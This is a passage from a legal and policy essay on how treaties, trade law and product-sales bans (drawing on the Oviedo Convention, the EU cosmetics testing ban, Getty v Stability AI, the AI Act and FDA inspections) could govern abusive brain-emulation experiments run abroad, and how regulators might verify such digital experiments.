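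The article therefore depends on a state's connection with the people in charge, wherever they do the work. The commentary suggests that a state could cover sponsors that have their head office in its territory, and those established there that plan or direct the research. The state could also cover researchers who help to direct the project and who live or work in its territory or are its nationals. Coverage may vary because each state applies its own law to decide who falls within its jurisdiction.

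A team working abroad has to follow only the protocol's principles, because some of the detailed provisions may be impractical there. The principles include informed consent, protection for people who cannot consent, confidentiality, a balance between risks and benefits, and ethical review. If the host country has no suitable ethics committee, the team must still submit its project to an independent body, and its home state may require review by a committee at home. But a home committee cannot authorise a project that the host country has refused.

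Some people will object that one country is imposing its ethics on another. The objection is reasonable when a rich country's rules could stop a poorer one from testing a cheap treatment it needs, and the commentary states that Article 29 is not intended to discourage such research where it is otherwise ethical. The objection is much less persuasive when the other country merely rents out servers, and Article 29 leaves that country free to regulate its own companies as it likes.

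The phrase "undertake or direct" is a more serious weakness. The commentary mentions organisations that conduct or fund research abroad, but the article does not mention funding. A parent company could pay a foreign subsidiary for its results and claim that it directed nothing.

### Who has joined

The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) gives the position on 14 November 2025:

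| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention | April 1997 | December 1999 | 31 |
| Protocol on human cloning | January 1998 | March 2001 | 24 |
| Protocol on biomedical research | January 2005 | September 2007 | 13 |

The newest members were Armenia, where the Convention took effect in February 2026, and Cyprus, where the research protocol took effect a month later. The UK, Germany and the United States had signed none of the three treaties. France, Spain and Switzerland had ratified the Convention but not the research protocol, so Article 29 did not bind their sponsors. The 13 states that had ratified the protocol included Norway, Portugal, Czechia and Türkiye, but none of the world's main centres of drug or AI development. Developers in San Francisco, London, Paris or Zurich therefore do not need to move to avoid Article 29.

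The UK and Germany stayed out for opposite reasons. Seatzu (2015), in *The Experience of the European Court of Human Rights*, draws on the legal scholar Roberto Andorno to explain that the UK found the Convention's standards too restrictive and Germany found them too permissive. Seatzu objects that both countries overlooked that the standards are minimums, which any state may exceed. This is a good answer to Germany, which could have kept its stricter rules, but not to the UK, because a state cannot go below a minimum. Drafters of an emulation treaty would have the same difficulty, and losing the countries that think the rules too strict would probably be worse, since developers would go there.

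Even a state that joins the Convention can enter a reservation against a provision that conflicts with its existing law. Armenia used a reservation to keep a law that lets families with three children of the same sex choose the sex of the next. Denmark excluded Greenland and the Faroe Islands from the Convention. An emulation developer could put its servers in an excluded territory, so an emulation treaty should either forbid such exclusions or treat the territory as a foreign country under its version of Article 29.

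A party can also leave the Convention or the protocol about three months after giving notice. A treaty on emulations could provide that a country's duties continue for any copy or saved state that exists when the country leaves.

### Who enforces the promises

National courts and authorities do nearly all the enforcement of the Convention, and no international body hears complaints that a state has broken it. Christian Byk, cited by Seatzu, thinks this does little damage because the Convention is subsidiary to national law. That may be true in a country whose courts and legislature take the subject seriously. But if a state joined an emulation treaty and then passed no law, the emulations there would have nobody to appeal to.

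The Council of Europe's Secretary General can ask any party to explain how its law implements the Convention. The party must reply, but the Convention provides no penalty for a poor answer.

Individuals cannot bring a case under the Oviedo Convention to the European Court of Human Rights, but the Court can consider the same facts if they also breach the European Convention on Human Rights, an older, separate treaty whose members include the UK and Germany. According to Seatzu, the Court at first tended to apply the Oviedo Convention directly, but later used it only where it matched rights in the older treaty or helped to explain them. Under the older treaty, treating a patient against their will is in principle an interference with private life. A living person might use this route against a state that let a firm copy their brain without consent. An emulation could do so only if the Court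 accepted it as a person.

Another possibility is an advisory opinion. Article 29 of the Convention (not of the research protocol) lets a party or the Council of Europe's bioethics committee ask the European Court of Human Rights how to interpret the treaty. The committee made a request in December 2019 (European Court of Human Rights, 2021), which the Court's *Case-law overview* describes as the first such request on which it had ruled. The committee asked about the minimum protection that states must provide for people with mental disorders. LawEuro's *Request for an advisory opinion under Article 29 of the Oviedo Convention* (2021), which reproduces the legal summary, reports that the Court rejected the questions as outside its competence.

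Asta (2022), in *The ECtHR's Decision to Dismiss the First Request*, expects the decision to put this power "back in the attic". A request about whether "everyone" includes emulations would probably fail too, since the states agreed to leave the meaning of that word to national law. An emulation treaty would therefore need its own complaints body. Engineers, source persons and campaign groups should be able to complain to it, because a mistreated emulation may be unable to contact anyone outside the firm.

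### A flat ban, as for cloning

A treaty could prohibit some emulation experiments outright. The Council of Europe did this for human cloning after scientists cloned mammals. The resulting protocol bans any intervention that seeks to create a human being "genetically identical to another human being alive or dead", according to a Council of Europe summary. It allows no exceptions, even for public safety or public health.

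This wording does not cover emulations. Even if a court accepted that an emulation was a human being, the emulation would have no genome, because it copies a brain's wiring rather than its genes. Identical twins show the difference, since they share genes but have different memories. The protocol also leaves each state to define "human being". When the Netherlands signed, it declared that the term meant only a human being who has been born, which would exclude emulations.

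The reasons for the cloning ban apply to brain emulation much better than its wording does. The Council of Europe wanted to protect people from exploitation and from threats to their identity, and a firm that owns 400 edited copies of a volunteer's mind poses both dangers. If "functionally identical" replaced "genetically identical", a developer could escape the ban with a trivial edit. A definition by origin avoids this, because the ban would cover any working emulation that a developer makes from a person's scan without authorisation. The words "seeking to create" and "living or dead" are worth keeping, because they cover failed attempts and people whose brains are scanned after death.

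Governments also seem to agree on bans faster than on systems of review. They opened the cloning protocol for signature less than a year after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. The research protocol opened for signature 13 years after its working party first met in January 1992, although the drafters suspended work for more than four of those years. Cloning was also an easier case, because nobody was selling human clones, whereas hospitals across Europe were already running trials and had established practices to defend. Emulation is now in the position that cloning was in then, so states could start with a narrow ban, for example on deliberately causing severe distress to a human emulation for commercial purposes, and negotiate the system of review afterwards.

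### Two newer instruments

The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, has attracted governments that avoided the Oviedo Convention, and the UK, the United States and the EU signed it on the first day. It may also suit emulations better, since they are software. But it exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also lets parties exclude activities that protect their national security, which the drafters of the Oviedo Convention refused to allow.

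In the worked example, all 400 variants were still in development when the harm occurred, so the exemption would apply unless a court decided that the variants had human rights or that the tests affected the volunteer's. Once the firm started selling the winning variant's work, the AI convention could apply, but its purpose is to protect people from AI systems. Neither Council of Europe treaty clearly covers emulation experiments, because one regulates research only on human beings and the other regulates software but largely exempts research.

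UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Neurotechnology here means devices and methods that measure or alter the nervous system, so the recommendation is more relevant to scanning a living volunteer than to running the emulation afterwards. UNESCO has more than 190 member states, including the UK and Germany, but they do not have to ratify a recommendation, and it does not bind them as a treaty would. A similar recommendation on emulations could state principles that most governments accept, while a smaller group makes them binding on itself. It would be a mistake for the smaller group to wait for the others, because governments are free to ignore a recommendation and allow the experiments anyway.

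### An Article 29 for emulations

A version of the protocol's Article 29 for emulations might read:

1. Each party shall ensure that nobody within its jurisdiction undertakes, directs or funds an emulation experiment outside its territory unless the experiment complies with the principles of this treaty.
2. Those principles include independent approval before the first run, a limit on the number of copies, consent from the source person and from every copy able to give it, and a duty to stop at signs of distress that the plan defines in advance.
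3. A party's jurisdiction covers companies with a head office or place of business in its territory, people who live or work there, and its nationals who help to direct an experiment. A company is responsible for the companies it controls.
4. If the host country has no independent committee competent to review emulation experiments, a committee in the party shall do so.
5. Nobody may send a brain scan, an emulation or a saved state out of a party's territory unless the recipient has agreed to follow the principles and accept inspection.
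6. The penalties shall be at least as severe as for the same conduct at home.

The first clause applies anywhere outside the party's territory, whereas the medical article refers to research "in a State not party". A developer that rents computers through several intermediaries may not know which country the computers are in, and not knowing should not be a defence.

The draft clearly covers the simplest case, in which the firm has its head office in a state party and rents servers in a country without rules. The firm would have to show a committee its plan for 400 variants, and the committee could refuse it or approve far fewer. If the firm went ahead anyway, a court in its home state could punish it even if it never sold anything.

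The firm might instead set up a subsidiary in the permissive country and buy the winning variant from it. The medical article might not cover this, but the draft would, because it mentions funding and makes the parent company responsible. However, the draft has no rule for customers, so the firm could still buy the variant from an independent company that it neither controls nor pays in advance.

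The company could avoid the rules more effectively by closing its office in the party and moving its staff, files and head office to the permissive country. The party's courts could still prosecute the chief engineer if that person were one of its nationals, as many countries prosecute citizens who commit sexual offences against children abroad. Investors who stayed behind could not lawfully fund the experiments. Moving the volunteer's scan without the required agreement would be an offence under the fifth clause, although a file can cross a border in minutes and no court could be sure of getting every copy back. These rules would make relocation expensive and unpleasant for an established company, but they would do less to deter a small team with one scan and money from elsewhere.

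A firm founded in the permissive country, with local staff, local investors and a local volunteer, would have none of the connections to member countries that the draft treaty covers. The treaty would bind the firm only if its government joined, and that government might see the firm as a reason not to join. But the firm's customers may live in countries that have joined.

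## Extending the condition to products developed abroad

A treaty cannot bind a firm whose government stays outside it, but the countries that have joined can decide what anyone may sell to their residents. For the firm in the worked example, those countries would have to decide whether to ban the sale of only the winning variant or also of the work it does for customers, and how closely a sale must be connected to the forbidden experiment for the ban to apply.

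There are three plausible connections between the product and the experiment that a law could use. A reliance test would bar the product only if the firm used the experiment's results to get permission to sell it. The FDA's rule on foreign data is a weak form of this test. A descent test would bar an emulation that was abused in the experiment, or that the firm made from one that was. A knowledge test would bar any product that benefited from what the firm learned. Existing laws on cosmetics, copyright and forced labour include versions of the first two tests, and trade-secrets law comes close to the third.

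### Cosmetics tested on animals

Cosmetics can go on sale in the EU without prior approval, but the manufacturer or importer must assess each product's safety and keep a written report on file for inspectors. Regulation 1223/2009 prohibits selling a cosmetic whose ingredients were tested on animals "in order to meet the requirements of this Regulation". EU lawmakers first adopted a sales ban in 1993 and postponed it three times while scientists looked for alternative tests, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Animal Testing Provisions in Regulation (EC) 1223/2009* (2013). The ban took full effect on 11 March 2013, although animal tests for several long-term harms still had no replacement.

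Three suppliers had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU so that cosmetics containing them could be sold in Japan and China. Their trade association asked an English court whether selling products with the same ingredients in Britain would be a crime, and the court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). EU Law Radar's *Case C-592/14, European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* sets out the rival readings of the ban. The association argued that the ban did not apply because the suppliers had tested to meet Asian requirements, not the Regulation's. Animal-protection groups argued that the tests barred the products whether or not anyone needed the results in Europe. The British government, following the Commission, thought the ban depended on whether anyone relied on the results.

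In September 2016 the court agreed with the government. The CJEU's press release, *EU law protects the EU market from cosmetic products containing ingredients* (2016), explains that a country may prohibit the sale if the EU safety report relies on the foreign tests. The place of testing is irrelevant, because companies could otherwise escape the ban by testing abroad. But a supplier may test abroad and sell in the EU if its safety report relies on other evidence. Keeping the foreign results in the product file does not by itself trigger the ban, according to Covington's *Highest EU Court Rules on Ban to Market Cosmetics Tested on Animals* (2016).

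In PersonalCareInsights' *Animal testing for cosmetics* (2023), Julia Baines of the campaign group PETA says a company can have its product tested in rabbits' eyes for Chinese regulators and still sell it in the EU, as long as it has equivalent data from a test without animals. Similarly, if a law required the firm in the worked example to prove that the winning variant was reliable, the firm could file only a gentle, properly approved test of that variant.

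Companies may also avoid the ban by testing for another purpose. The Commission considers that tests done to satisfy laws on other kinds of product do not trigger the ban, and about 90% of cosmetic ingredients have other uses. An emulation developer could similarly claim that it ran the harmful experiment for a different product.

The disclosure duty in Article 11 of the Regulation is worth copying. As quoted in the CJEU's *European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients v Secretary of State for Business* (2016), the article requires a product's file to include data on any animal testing that the manufacturer or its suppliers performed, even tests done for other countries' regulators. The duty therefore covers more tests than the ban does. A similar duty for brain-emulation experiments would at least let an authority learn about those it could not punish.

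### What the cosmetics ban changed abroad

There is little evidence that the ban reduced testing outside Europe. The number of animals used for cosmetics testing in EU laboratories fell from 8,988 in 2004 to 344 in 2009. But in its assessment, the Commission found that about 90% of the testing already took place outside the EU in 2008, and that many manufacturers had moved it years earlier. The Commission estimated that laboratories abroad used between 15,000 and 27,000 animals a year for EU cosmetics. It expected the 2013 ban to spare some of them but could not reliably estimate how many, because suppliers often test an ingredient without a particular market in mind. After 2013, the Commission stopped giving animal numbers in its reports on the ban.

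Campaigners are more confident. Humane Society International wrote in The Independent that the Japanese company Shiseido would end nearly all its animal testing in direct response to the ban. It also says that the EU's example paved the way for similar laws in Israel, India, Norway, Iceland and Switzerland. On another page, however, it credits its own campaign with a wave of national measures that includes India's. Both claims may be partly true, but nobody seems to have separated the effect of the market from that of the campaigning.

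The ban probably did more to encourage other ways of testing. Companies and campaigners told the Commission that the deadlines had sped up research. Scientists validated 13 alternative methods between 2003 and 2009 (about 1.9 a year), up from six between 1998 and 2002 (about 1.2 a year). An emulation rule might likewise push developers towards partial models that cannot suffer.

Inspectors have found few violations. The European Commission's *Development, validation and legal acceptance of methods alternative to animal testing* (2016) reported one, by an importer whom the authorities prosecuted and fined. The Commission's 2018 report of the same name added two, which the authorities asked the companies to correct. The number may be low because companies complied, but no country ran inspections specifically for the ban, and some files contained only a statement that nobody had tested on animals.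 One country told the Commission that long supply chains made such statements difficult to verify.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Under British copyright law, importing a foreign-made copy for business can be unlawful if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright and the importer knows this or has reason to believe it. A rule on emulations could similarly bar any emulation that would have been illegal to make at home.

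Getty Images, which licenses photographs, tried to apply the copyright rule to an AI model. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, had learned from millions of pictures, many of them Getty's. Getty also claimed that the training had infringed its copyright in Britain, but it dropped that claim at the end of the trial. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability's witnesses testified that all the training had taken place on servers outside the UK, and its limited records made it hard to show anything else. That left the argument, summarised by Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that the model was an infringing copy because producing its weights in Britain would have been an infringement. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts.)

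The High Court rejected this in November 2025. The judge accepted that an imported "article" can be intangible, as Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* explains, so software is not automatically exempt. But the weights were not an infringing copy, because they had never stored Getty's pictures. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI*, quotes the judge's conclusion that the copying during development was "of no relevance".

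A few days later, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result on different facts. The music-rights organisation GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, and the court found that the models contained them in a form that users could reproduce. According to Mondaq's *AI And Copyright*, the court established this by comparing the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers. The two judgments suggest that a claimant has a much better chance when the original can still be recovered from the product.

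An emulation would keep far more of its original than Stable Diffusion kept of a photograph, and a copy of a distressed variant might even remember the distress. But the firm could restore a state saved before the distress began and sell a copy with no trace of it. The winning variant may never have been distressed at all, because the firm had 392 others to choose from. If a drafter imitated the British rule, and the courts read it as the High Court did, the firm could lawfully sell nearly all of the variants.

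A legislature may still be able to regulate how a model was made, because the judge was interpreting two words in a 1988 statute and a new law could use others. Her interpretation may also be overturned. She gave Getty permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt 2025). Getty took it to the Court of Appeal, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still describes the appeal as current.

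### The AI Act's copyright duty

The EU has tried to avoid the same problem by putting a duty on the seller. Article 53 of its AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting copyright owners who have reserved their works from automated copying. According to Recital 106, part of the Act's introductory text, the duty applies wherever the model was trained, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU by training under weaker rules elsewhere. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

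However, recitals explain a law but do not bind anyone on their own. A developer could argue that EU copyright law does not apply outside the EU, so training in a country that allows it breaks no EU law and the policy has nothing to forbid. A court would have good reason to reject that reading, because it would make the recital almost pointless, but an emulation rule should not depend on a court doing so. Its binding text should list the conditions that every developer must meet and state that they apply to experiments anywhere.

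Article 2 of the Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research as well, along with their output.

An emulation law could exempt work before sale and still make a product's access to the market depend on how it was developed. The Act already does this with its copyright duty, which applies at sale but covers how the product was trained. An emulation law of this kind would do nothing about experiments that never lead to a product. The exemption for pure research is more dangerous, because the firm could call the 400 runs science, never sell any of those variants, and build a product from what it had learned.

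### The Forced Labour Regulation

The EU's Forced Labour Regulation (2024/3015), which applies from 14 December 2027, bars a product if anyone used forced labour at any stage of making it, including in the supply chain. The ban applies even if the product is identical to one made without forced labour and the seller never relied on that labour to prove anything. Of the precedents here, the regulation is the closest to what an emulation rule would have to do.

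Its definition of forced labour comes from a 1930 convention of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. It covers work that "any person" is made to do under threat of a penalty and has not offered to do voluntarily. The winning variant works without pay for a firm that deleted the other 399, so the definition largely fits, although the variant may not count as a "person".

The authorities have to prove that somebody used forced labour, and the Commission leads the investigation when the suspected abuse happened outside the EU. If a company refuses to give information without a good reason, or obstructs the inquiry, the authorities may decide on the facts they have. American law is stricter about goods from Xinjiang in China. Since June 2022, US customs officers have presumed that these goods involve forced labour unless the importer provides clear and convincing evidence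 that they don't. A drafter could apply the European approach to emulations in general but presume a breach when a developer has no usable records, since a developer in a permissive country could otherwise avoid a finding against it by keeping none.

Two changes would be necessary. Deleted variants are arguably not a "stage" in making the chosen one, just as rejected designs are not a stage in making a shirt. The rule should therefore expressly cover any run that helped the developer choose, compare or test what it sells.

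The remedy would also have to change. When authorities find a violation, they can order a company to withdraw its products and dispose of them. If only a replaceable part is tainted, the company has to dispose of only that part. The Council of the EU gives the examples of a car, whose maker can replace the offending part, and a tomato sauce, which the company must dispose of entirely if forced workers picked the tomatoes. An emulation is more like the sauce, but an order to dispose of it could mean killing the subject that the rule exists to protect. Even a sales ban alone could tempt the firm to delete a variant that no longer earned money. A ban on selling an emulation would therefore have to include a duty to preserve it and funding for its care.

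### Would trade law allow it?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to treat imports worse than similar goods made at home or imported from other members. A foreign developer could argue that its emulation does the same work as a lawful one and that the importing country is discriminating against it because of how it was developed abroad. *The Effects of Domestic Regulation*, a law-journal article on cosmetics testing bans, argues that WTO agreements limit how far a country can change conduct beyond its borders. No WTO panel has ruled on the cosmetics ban, but Canada and Norway challenged a similar measure in *EC – Seal Products*.

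In 2009 the EU banned seal products because its public objected to the way hunters killed seals. It made exceptions, notably for products from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. In May 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, which is a permitted ground for restricting trade. Canada had pointed out that Europeans tolerate comparable suffering in slaughterhouses and in other hunts. The Appellate Body replied that a member need not treat similar moral concerns in the same way. This part of the ruling would help to answer opponents of an emulation rule who point to the suffering tolerated in laboratory mice.

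The EU nevertheless lost on how it had applied the ban. Virtually all of Greenland's seal products qualified for the indigenous exception, while most Canadian and Norwegian products did not. The criteria were so vague that hunts that looked commercial could qualify, and the EU had not explained how the exception fitted its concern for seals, which can suffer just as much in a traditional hunt. It had also done less to help Canadian Inuit qualify than to help Greenland's Inuit. The EU rewrote its exceptions in 2015 and kept the ban.

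This suggests that a rule on emulations must bind domestic developers at least as strictly as foreign ones. An exception for the country's own hospitals or armed forces would invite the argument that defeated the EU, because an emulation in a military laboratory can presumably suffer as much as one in a start-up. Foreign developers must also have a realistic way to comply. If the rule required approval from an ethics committee that considered only local applications, a foreign firm could never sell there, however well it treated its emulations.

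The seal ruling leaves two problems. The first is that the Appellate Body expressly declined to decide whether a country may protect its morals against conduct entirely outside its territory. The second is showing that the public cares, which the EU could do. On cosmetics, polls that campaigners gave the Commission found that 60% to 88% of citizens favoured a complete ban on animal testing. A government could not yet produce similar figures for emulations, so it would be wise to hold a public consultation before legislating.

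Services fall under a separate WTO agreement, which has its own exception for public morals. Antigua and Barbuda used that agreement to challenge American laws against remote gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted the laws' moral purpose but found that the United States had not shown it applied them equally to domestic betting on horse races. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a country that loses before a panel can block the result by appealing. A developer's home government might skip the WTO and retaliate directly.

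### Reliance, descent or knowledge

The table applies the three tests to the worked example, on the assumption that the firm sells the winner's work in a country that has adopted the test.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | What somebody must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Evidence from the 400 runs, if a law makes the firm prove something about the winner | Using the runs to pick the winner, then testing it properly | That the evidence on file came from the forbidden runs |
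| Descent | The winner and its copies, if taking part in the experiment is enough | A new emulation that uses only the lessons | The history of the emulation on sale, back to the scan |
| Knowledge | Any product that the lessons improved, including one made from another person's scan | Little on paper, but a great deal that nobody can trace | What the developer knew and how it affected the product |

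A reliance test is the easiest to enforce because the seller's file already contains the evidence. It suits research on emulated patients, but it would not catch any violations when the product is office work done by the winning emulation.

The descent test depends heavily on which copies count as abused. If only the eight distressed variants count, the firm can sell any of the others. It would be better to count every variant in a rule-breaking experiment, because the firm found the winner by running the whole group, and the distressed variants suffered in the process. The firm then could not sell the winner, even if the winner was content.

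The firm would then look for a way to cut the line of descent. It could make a fresh copy of the volunteer's original scan and apply the same edits that had produced the winner, creating an emulation that had never taken part in the experiment. A drafter can close most of this gap by treating the list of edits as a descendant of the forbidden runs, since an investigator can compare those specific changes with the product. The firm might also train an ordinary AI system on the winner's work and sell that. The rule should cover this system too, even though it would contain no emulation, or the firm could keep the profits by changing the format. There is a precedent in American consumer protection. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos, after alleging that it had misled those users.

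The strongest argument for a knowledge test is that the firm may have wanted only the knowledge. If it learns that a certain edit improves concentration, it can discard every emulation it has made, buy another volunteer's scan, and apply the edit to that. EU trade-secrets law shows that such a test is possible. It treats goods as infringing if their design, production or marketing benefits significantly from an unlawfully obtained secret, and it holds liable a seller who knew this or ought to have known.

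But unlike a stolen secret, knowledge from an abusive experiment has no owner who wants it back. Once the firm published its finding, a strict knowledge test would bar honest developers who had read the paper, possibly forever. If the finding led to a treatment for dementia, patients would lose it because of a wrong they had no part in. Developers would also have to prove that they had not learned from the experiment, which is close to impossible.

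The most defensible choice is to make descent the general rule and add reliance wherever a regulator already requires evidence. A limited knowledge test could apply only to people who ran, ordered or paid for the experiment, and to buyers who knew about it. It could bar them from selling for as long as the head start they gained. If a lawful programme would have needed three years to find the edit and the firm found it in one, the firm would have to wait two years before selling anything based on it, while everyone else could use it at once. The estimate would be rough, and a firm that expected the wait might still think the experiment worthwhile, so the state would still need ordinary penalties.

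### Work sold from a distance

Unlike a bottle of shampoo, an emulation does not have to enter the country where its customer is. A customer could send a spreadsheet to a developer over the internet and receive an analysis an hour later, while the emulation stayed on a server abroad. A ban on importing emulations, or on placing them on the market, might not cover this.

The AI Act is a useful model because it applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their AI systems' output inside it. An emulation law could similarly bar anyone from supplying the work of a tainted emulation to customers in the country, wherever the emulation runs. The Act also requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU before selling there. The same requirement in an emulation law would give the authorities someone to question and, if the law allowed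 it, to fine.

A firm with no staff or property in the country could ignore these rules, so the duty would also have to fall on its customers. The law could require a bank or hospital that hired emulated workers to check where they came from and refuse any without a provenance record. Large buyers already make such checks for other reasons, and they have assets that a court can reach. It would be unfair to expect the same of someone who pays a few dollars for help with a letter, so for small customers, authorities could instead order payment companies and app stores to stop dealing with the seller, as some countries do with illegal gambling sites.

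### Selling through an intermediary

The firm could also sell the winning emulation to an unconnected company, which might resell it or use it internally. A descent test deals with simple resale, because the bar applies to the emulation whoever owns it. Each reseller should have to pass on the record it received. Otherwise long supply chains would make companies' statements about emulations hard to check, as they did for cosmetics inspectors.

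An American copyright case suggests that courts can hold a company liable even when it gets the disputed material through a third party. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a legal search tool, but Thomson Reuters refused to license its summaries of court judgments. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), ROSS then obtained thousands of memos that a third party had built from those summaries, and trained its tool on them. The trial judge held that this was not fair use, and the appeals court agreed. But Thomson Reuters could compare the memos with its own text, and someone investigating an emulation would rarely have anything similar to check it against.

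Suppose a consultancy in the permissive country buys the winner, has it write reports, and sells them under the names of human staff. A ban on the winner's work would cover every report, but the authorities couldn't tell from a well-written report who wrote it, so they would need the consultancy's records or an informant. The law could at least require sellers to declare whether an emulation did the work, with a penalty for lying. The authorities could then act without first proving the emulation's whole history.

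The bar also needs a limit. If the winner writes code for a braking system, and a carmaker that knows nothing about the winner installs it, barring the cars would punish the wrong people and might give foreign governments a reasonable complaint under trade law. The rule could cover the work an emulation does for paying customers and products that consist mainly of that work. Further down the chain, it could apply only to companies that knew where the work came from or deliberately avoided finding out. This would make the software company that sold the code liable, but not the carmaker. A developer could exploit this limit by hiding an emulation's work inside larger products, but each extra step would require sharing the profits with another company and trusting more people to keep quiet.

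## Checking experiments that run as software

A ban on selling a tainted emulation works only if the authorities can find out how the developer made it. In the worked example, the firm holds every record of its 400 runs and can alter or delete them all. Drug sponsors keep their own records too, but an inspector can compare those records with evidence the sponsor doesn't control.

### What a clinical inspector compares

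Ayalew explains that an FDA inspector at a trial site may review consent forms, medical records, test results, drug records and staff qualifications. If the sponsor told the agency that a participant's blood pressure fell in the sixth week, the inspector can look for the original note from that week. The inspector also checks whether the clinic followed the approved plan and whether an ethics committee oversaw the trial.

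These checks work because people outside a trial have evidence about it. A participant's doctor may have kept a file on them for years. The supplier knows how many pills it sent, so the pills that participants took, returned or lost should add up to that number. A consent form is signed by somebody the inspector could try to find. Anyone who invented a patient would have to make all this evidence agree.

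Honest clinics make mistakes as well. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists common problems such as inaccurate case histories, departures from the plan, poor control of the drug supply and unreported harms. *FDA clinical trials in 2026*, a review by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds late source data and insufficient audit trails.

Inspections sometimes expose fraud. In 2014 inspectors from the French medicines agency visited GVK Biosciences, a contract research company in Hyderabad, India, and found that staff had manipulated volunteers' heart tracings in studies of generic drugs, apparently for at least five years. In January 2015 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines that relied on the company's studies and lacked adequate data from elsewhere. It had no evidence that any of them had harmed patients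 or failed to work.

A heart tracing comes from one person's body, so an expert has some chance of noticing when a clinic files the same person's tracing under several names. But the fraud went on for years while European authorities approved medicines based on the company's data. The problem continues, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the FDA has written to several Chinese testing laboratories about falsified data and has noticed an increase in unreliable tests of medical devices.

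### How many sites inspectors reach

*Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covers the trials behind the drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in the 2008 financial year. The FDA had inspected 45 of 6,485 foreign sites (0.7%) and 102 of 5,459 domestic sites (1.9%). It had inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved, including Peru, which supplied 13,628 participants, the fourth-largest number.

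Those percentages slightly understate what the FDA learned. Its reviewers mainly picked sites with many participants, and sometimes sites with inconsistent data, so a typical visit covered more of the evidence than a visit to a random site would have. But each visit cost about $40,000, and inspectors generally had a week, including travel, which they could not easily extend if they found serious problems.

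Timing is a worse problem for anyone who wants to copy the system. Most inspections took place after the sponsor had applied to sell the drug. An earlier report from the HHS Office of Inspector General (2007) found that 75% of the inspections between 2000 and 2005 were surveillance inspections, which generally looked at completed trials. It also found that the FDA did more inspections to verify data than to check that participants were protected. Inspectors can still interview patients after a drug trial ends, but an emulation developer may have deleted every subject by then.

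FDA research inspections have since risen from about 650 in the 2021 financial year to over 1,000 in 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*. The FDA finished classifying 1,076 inspections in 2024, including 609 of clinical investigators. It decided that 15 of the 609 called for official action and another 110 for voluntary correction. These totals combine American and foreign sites and don't include the number of sites the FDA could have inspected, so they can't show whether the 0.7% has improved. According to Ayalew, about 21% of some 8,500 inspections from 2012 to 2022 took place outside the United States.

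The rise since 2021 is partly a recovery from the pandemic. Citeline's *US FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies* reports that Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, found that the numbers of inspections and investigators had both fallen since 2017. Investigators also complained that the FDA's drug centre overrode their recommendations on how serious problems were.

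The FDA's September 2026 editorial on foreign trials came from the heads of its drug, biologics and device centres, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*. They intend to inspect more early-stage trials, and BioSpace quotes the agency as saying it has already added inspectors at its China office. The FDA will also publish cases where a site, its staff or its documents are unavailable, or where the host insists on terms the agency cannot accept, according to the law firm Goodwin. A regulator of emulations could similarly name the hosting companies and countries that turn its inspectors away, so that developers know the risk before renting servers there.

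Emulation experiments are entirely digital, so inspectors could try to check them remotely. The FDA introduced remote assessments during the pandemic, using video calls and records that companies volunteered. It completed 35 remote assessments of clinical investigators in 2021 and none in 2024, and it states that a remote assessment is "not equivalent" to a visit. A remote inspector of emulations would also see only the computers that the developer chose to connect.

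### What remains when the subject is a file

Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that emulations could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". A developer can move a copy to another computer, run it there and delete it, while the original stays where the inspector expects to find it. Since no outside doctor examines the subject, the developer can also invent a log for a run that never happened, or record no distress in a run where the emulation begged for it to stop.

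Some clinical checks would still work. The source person had relatives and probably a medical file. A laboratory handled the brain tissue, and a team spent a long time scanning it. An inspector can question the engineers separately about what they did. The experiment also ran on physical machines that used electricity and cost money.

Inspectors can also do a rough equivalent of the pill counts used in drug trials by counting processor-hours. Emulations are too easy to copy to be counted like pills, but a processor can do only so much work in an hour. The hours a firm paid for should equal the hours it used for declared runs, other work and idle time. If the firm rented a million processor-hours and can explain only 700,000, the inspector has reason to ask about the other 300,000.

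Software offers one check that medicine lacks, because an inspector could restore the saved state and repeat the run. If the result matched the log, the log would be much harder to doubt. Some proposals for verifying AI training have inspectors repeat a sample of the training in this way. But repeating an abusive run of an emulation would mean abusing another copy. Inspectors could repeat harmless stretches of a run or the calculations that led up to the run, but they should stop before any point where the log records distress. A developer might exploit this by recording distress wherever it did not want anybody to look, so a regulator would have to treat frequent records of distress as a reason to investigate.

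### Registration and the chance of finding an abusive run

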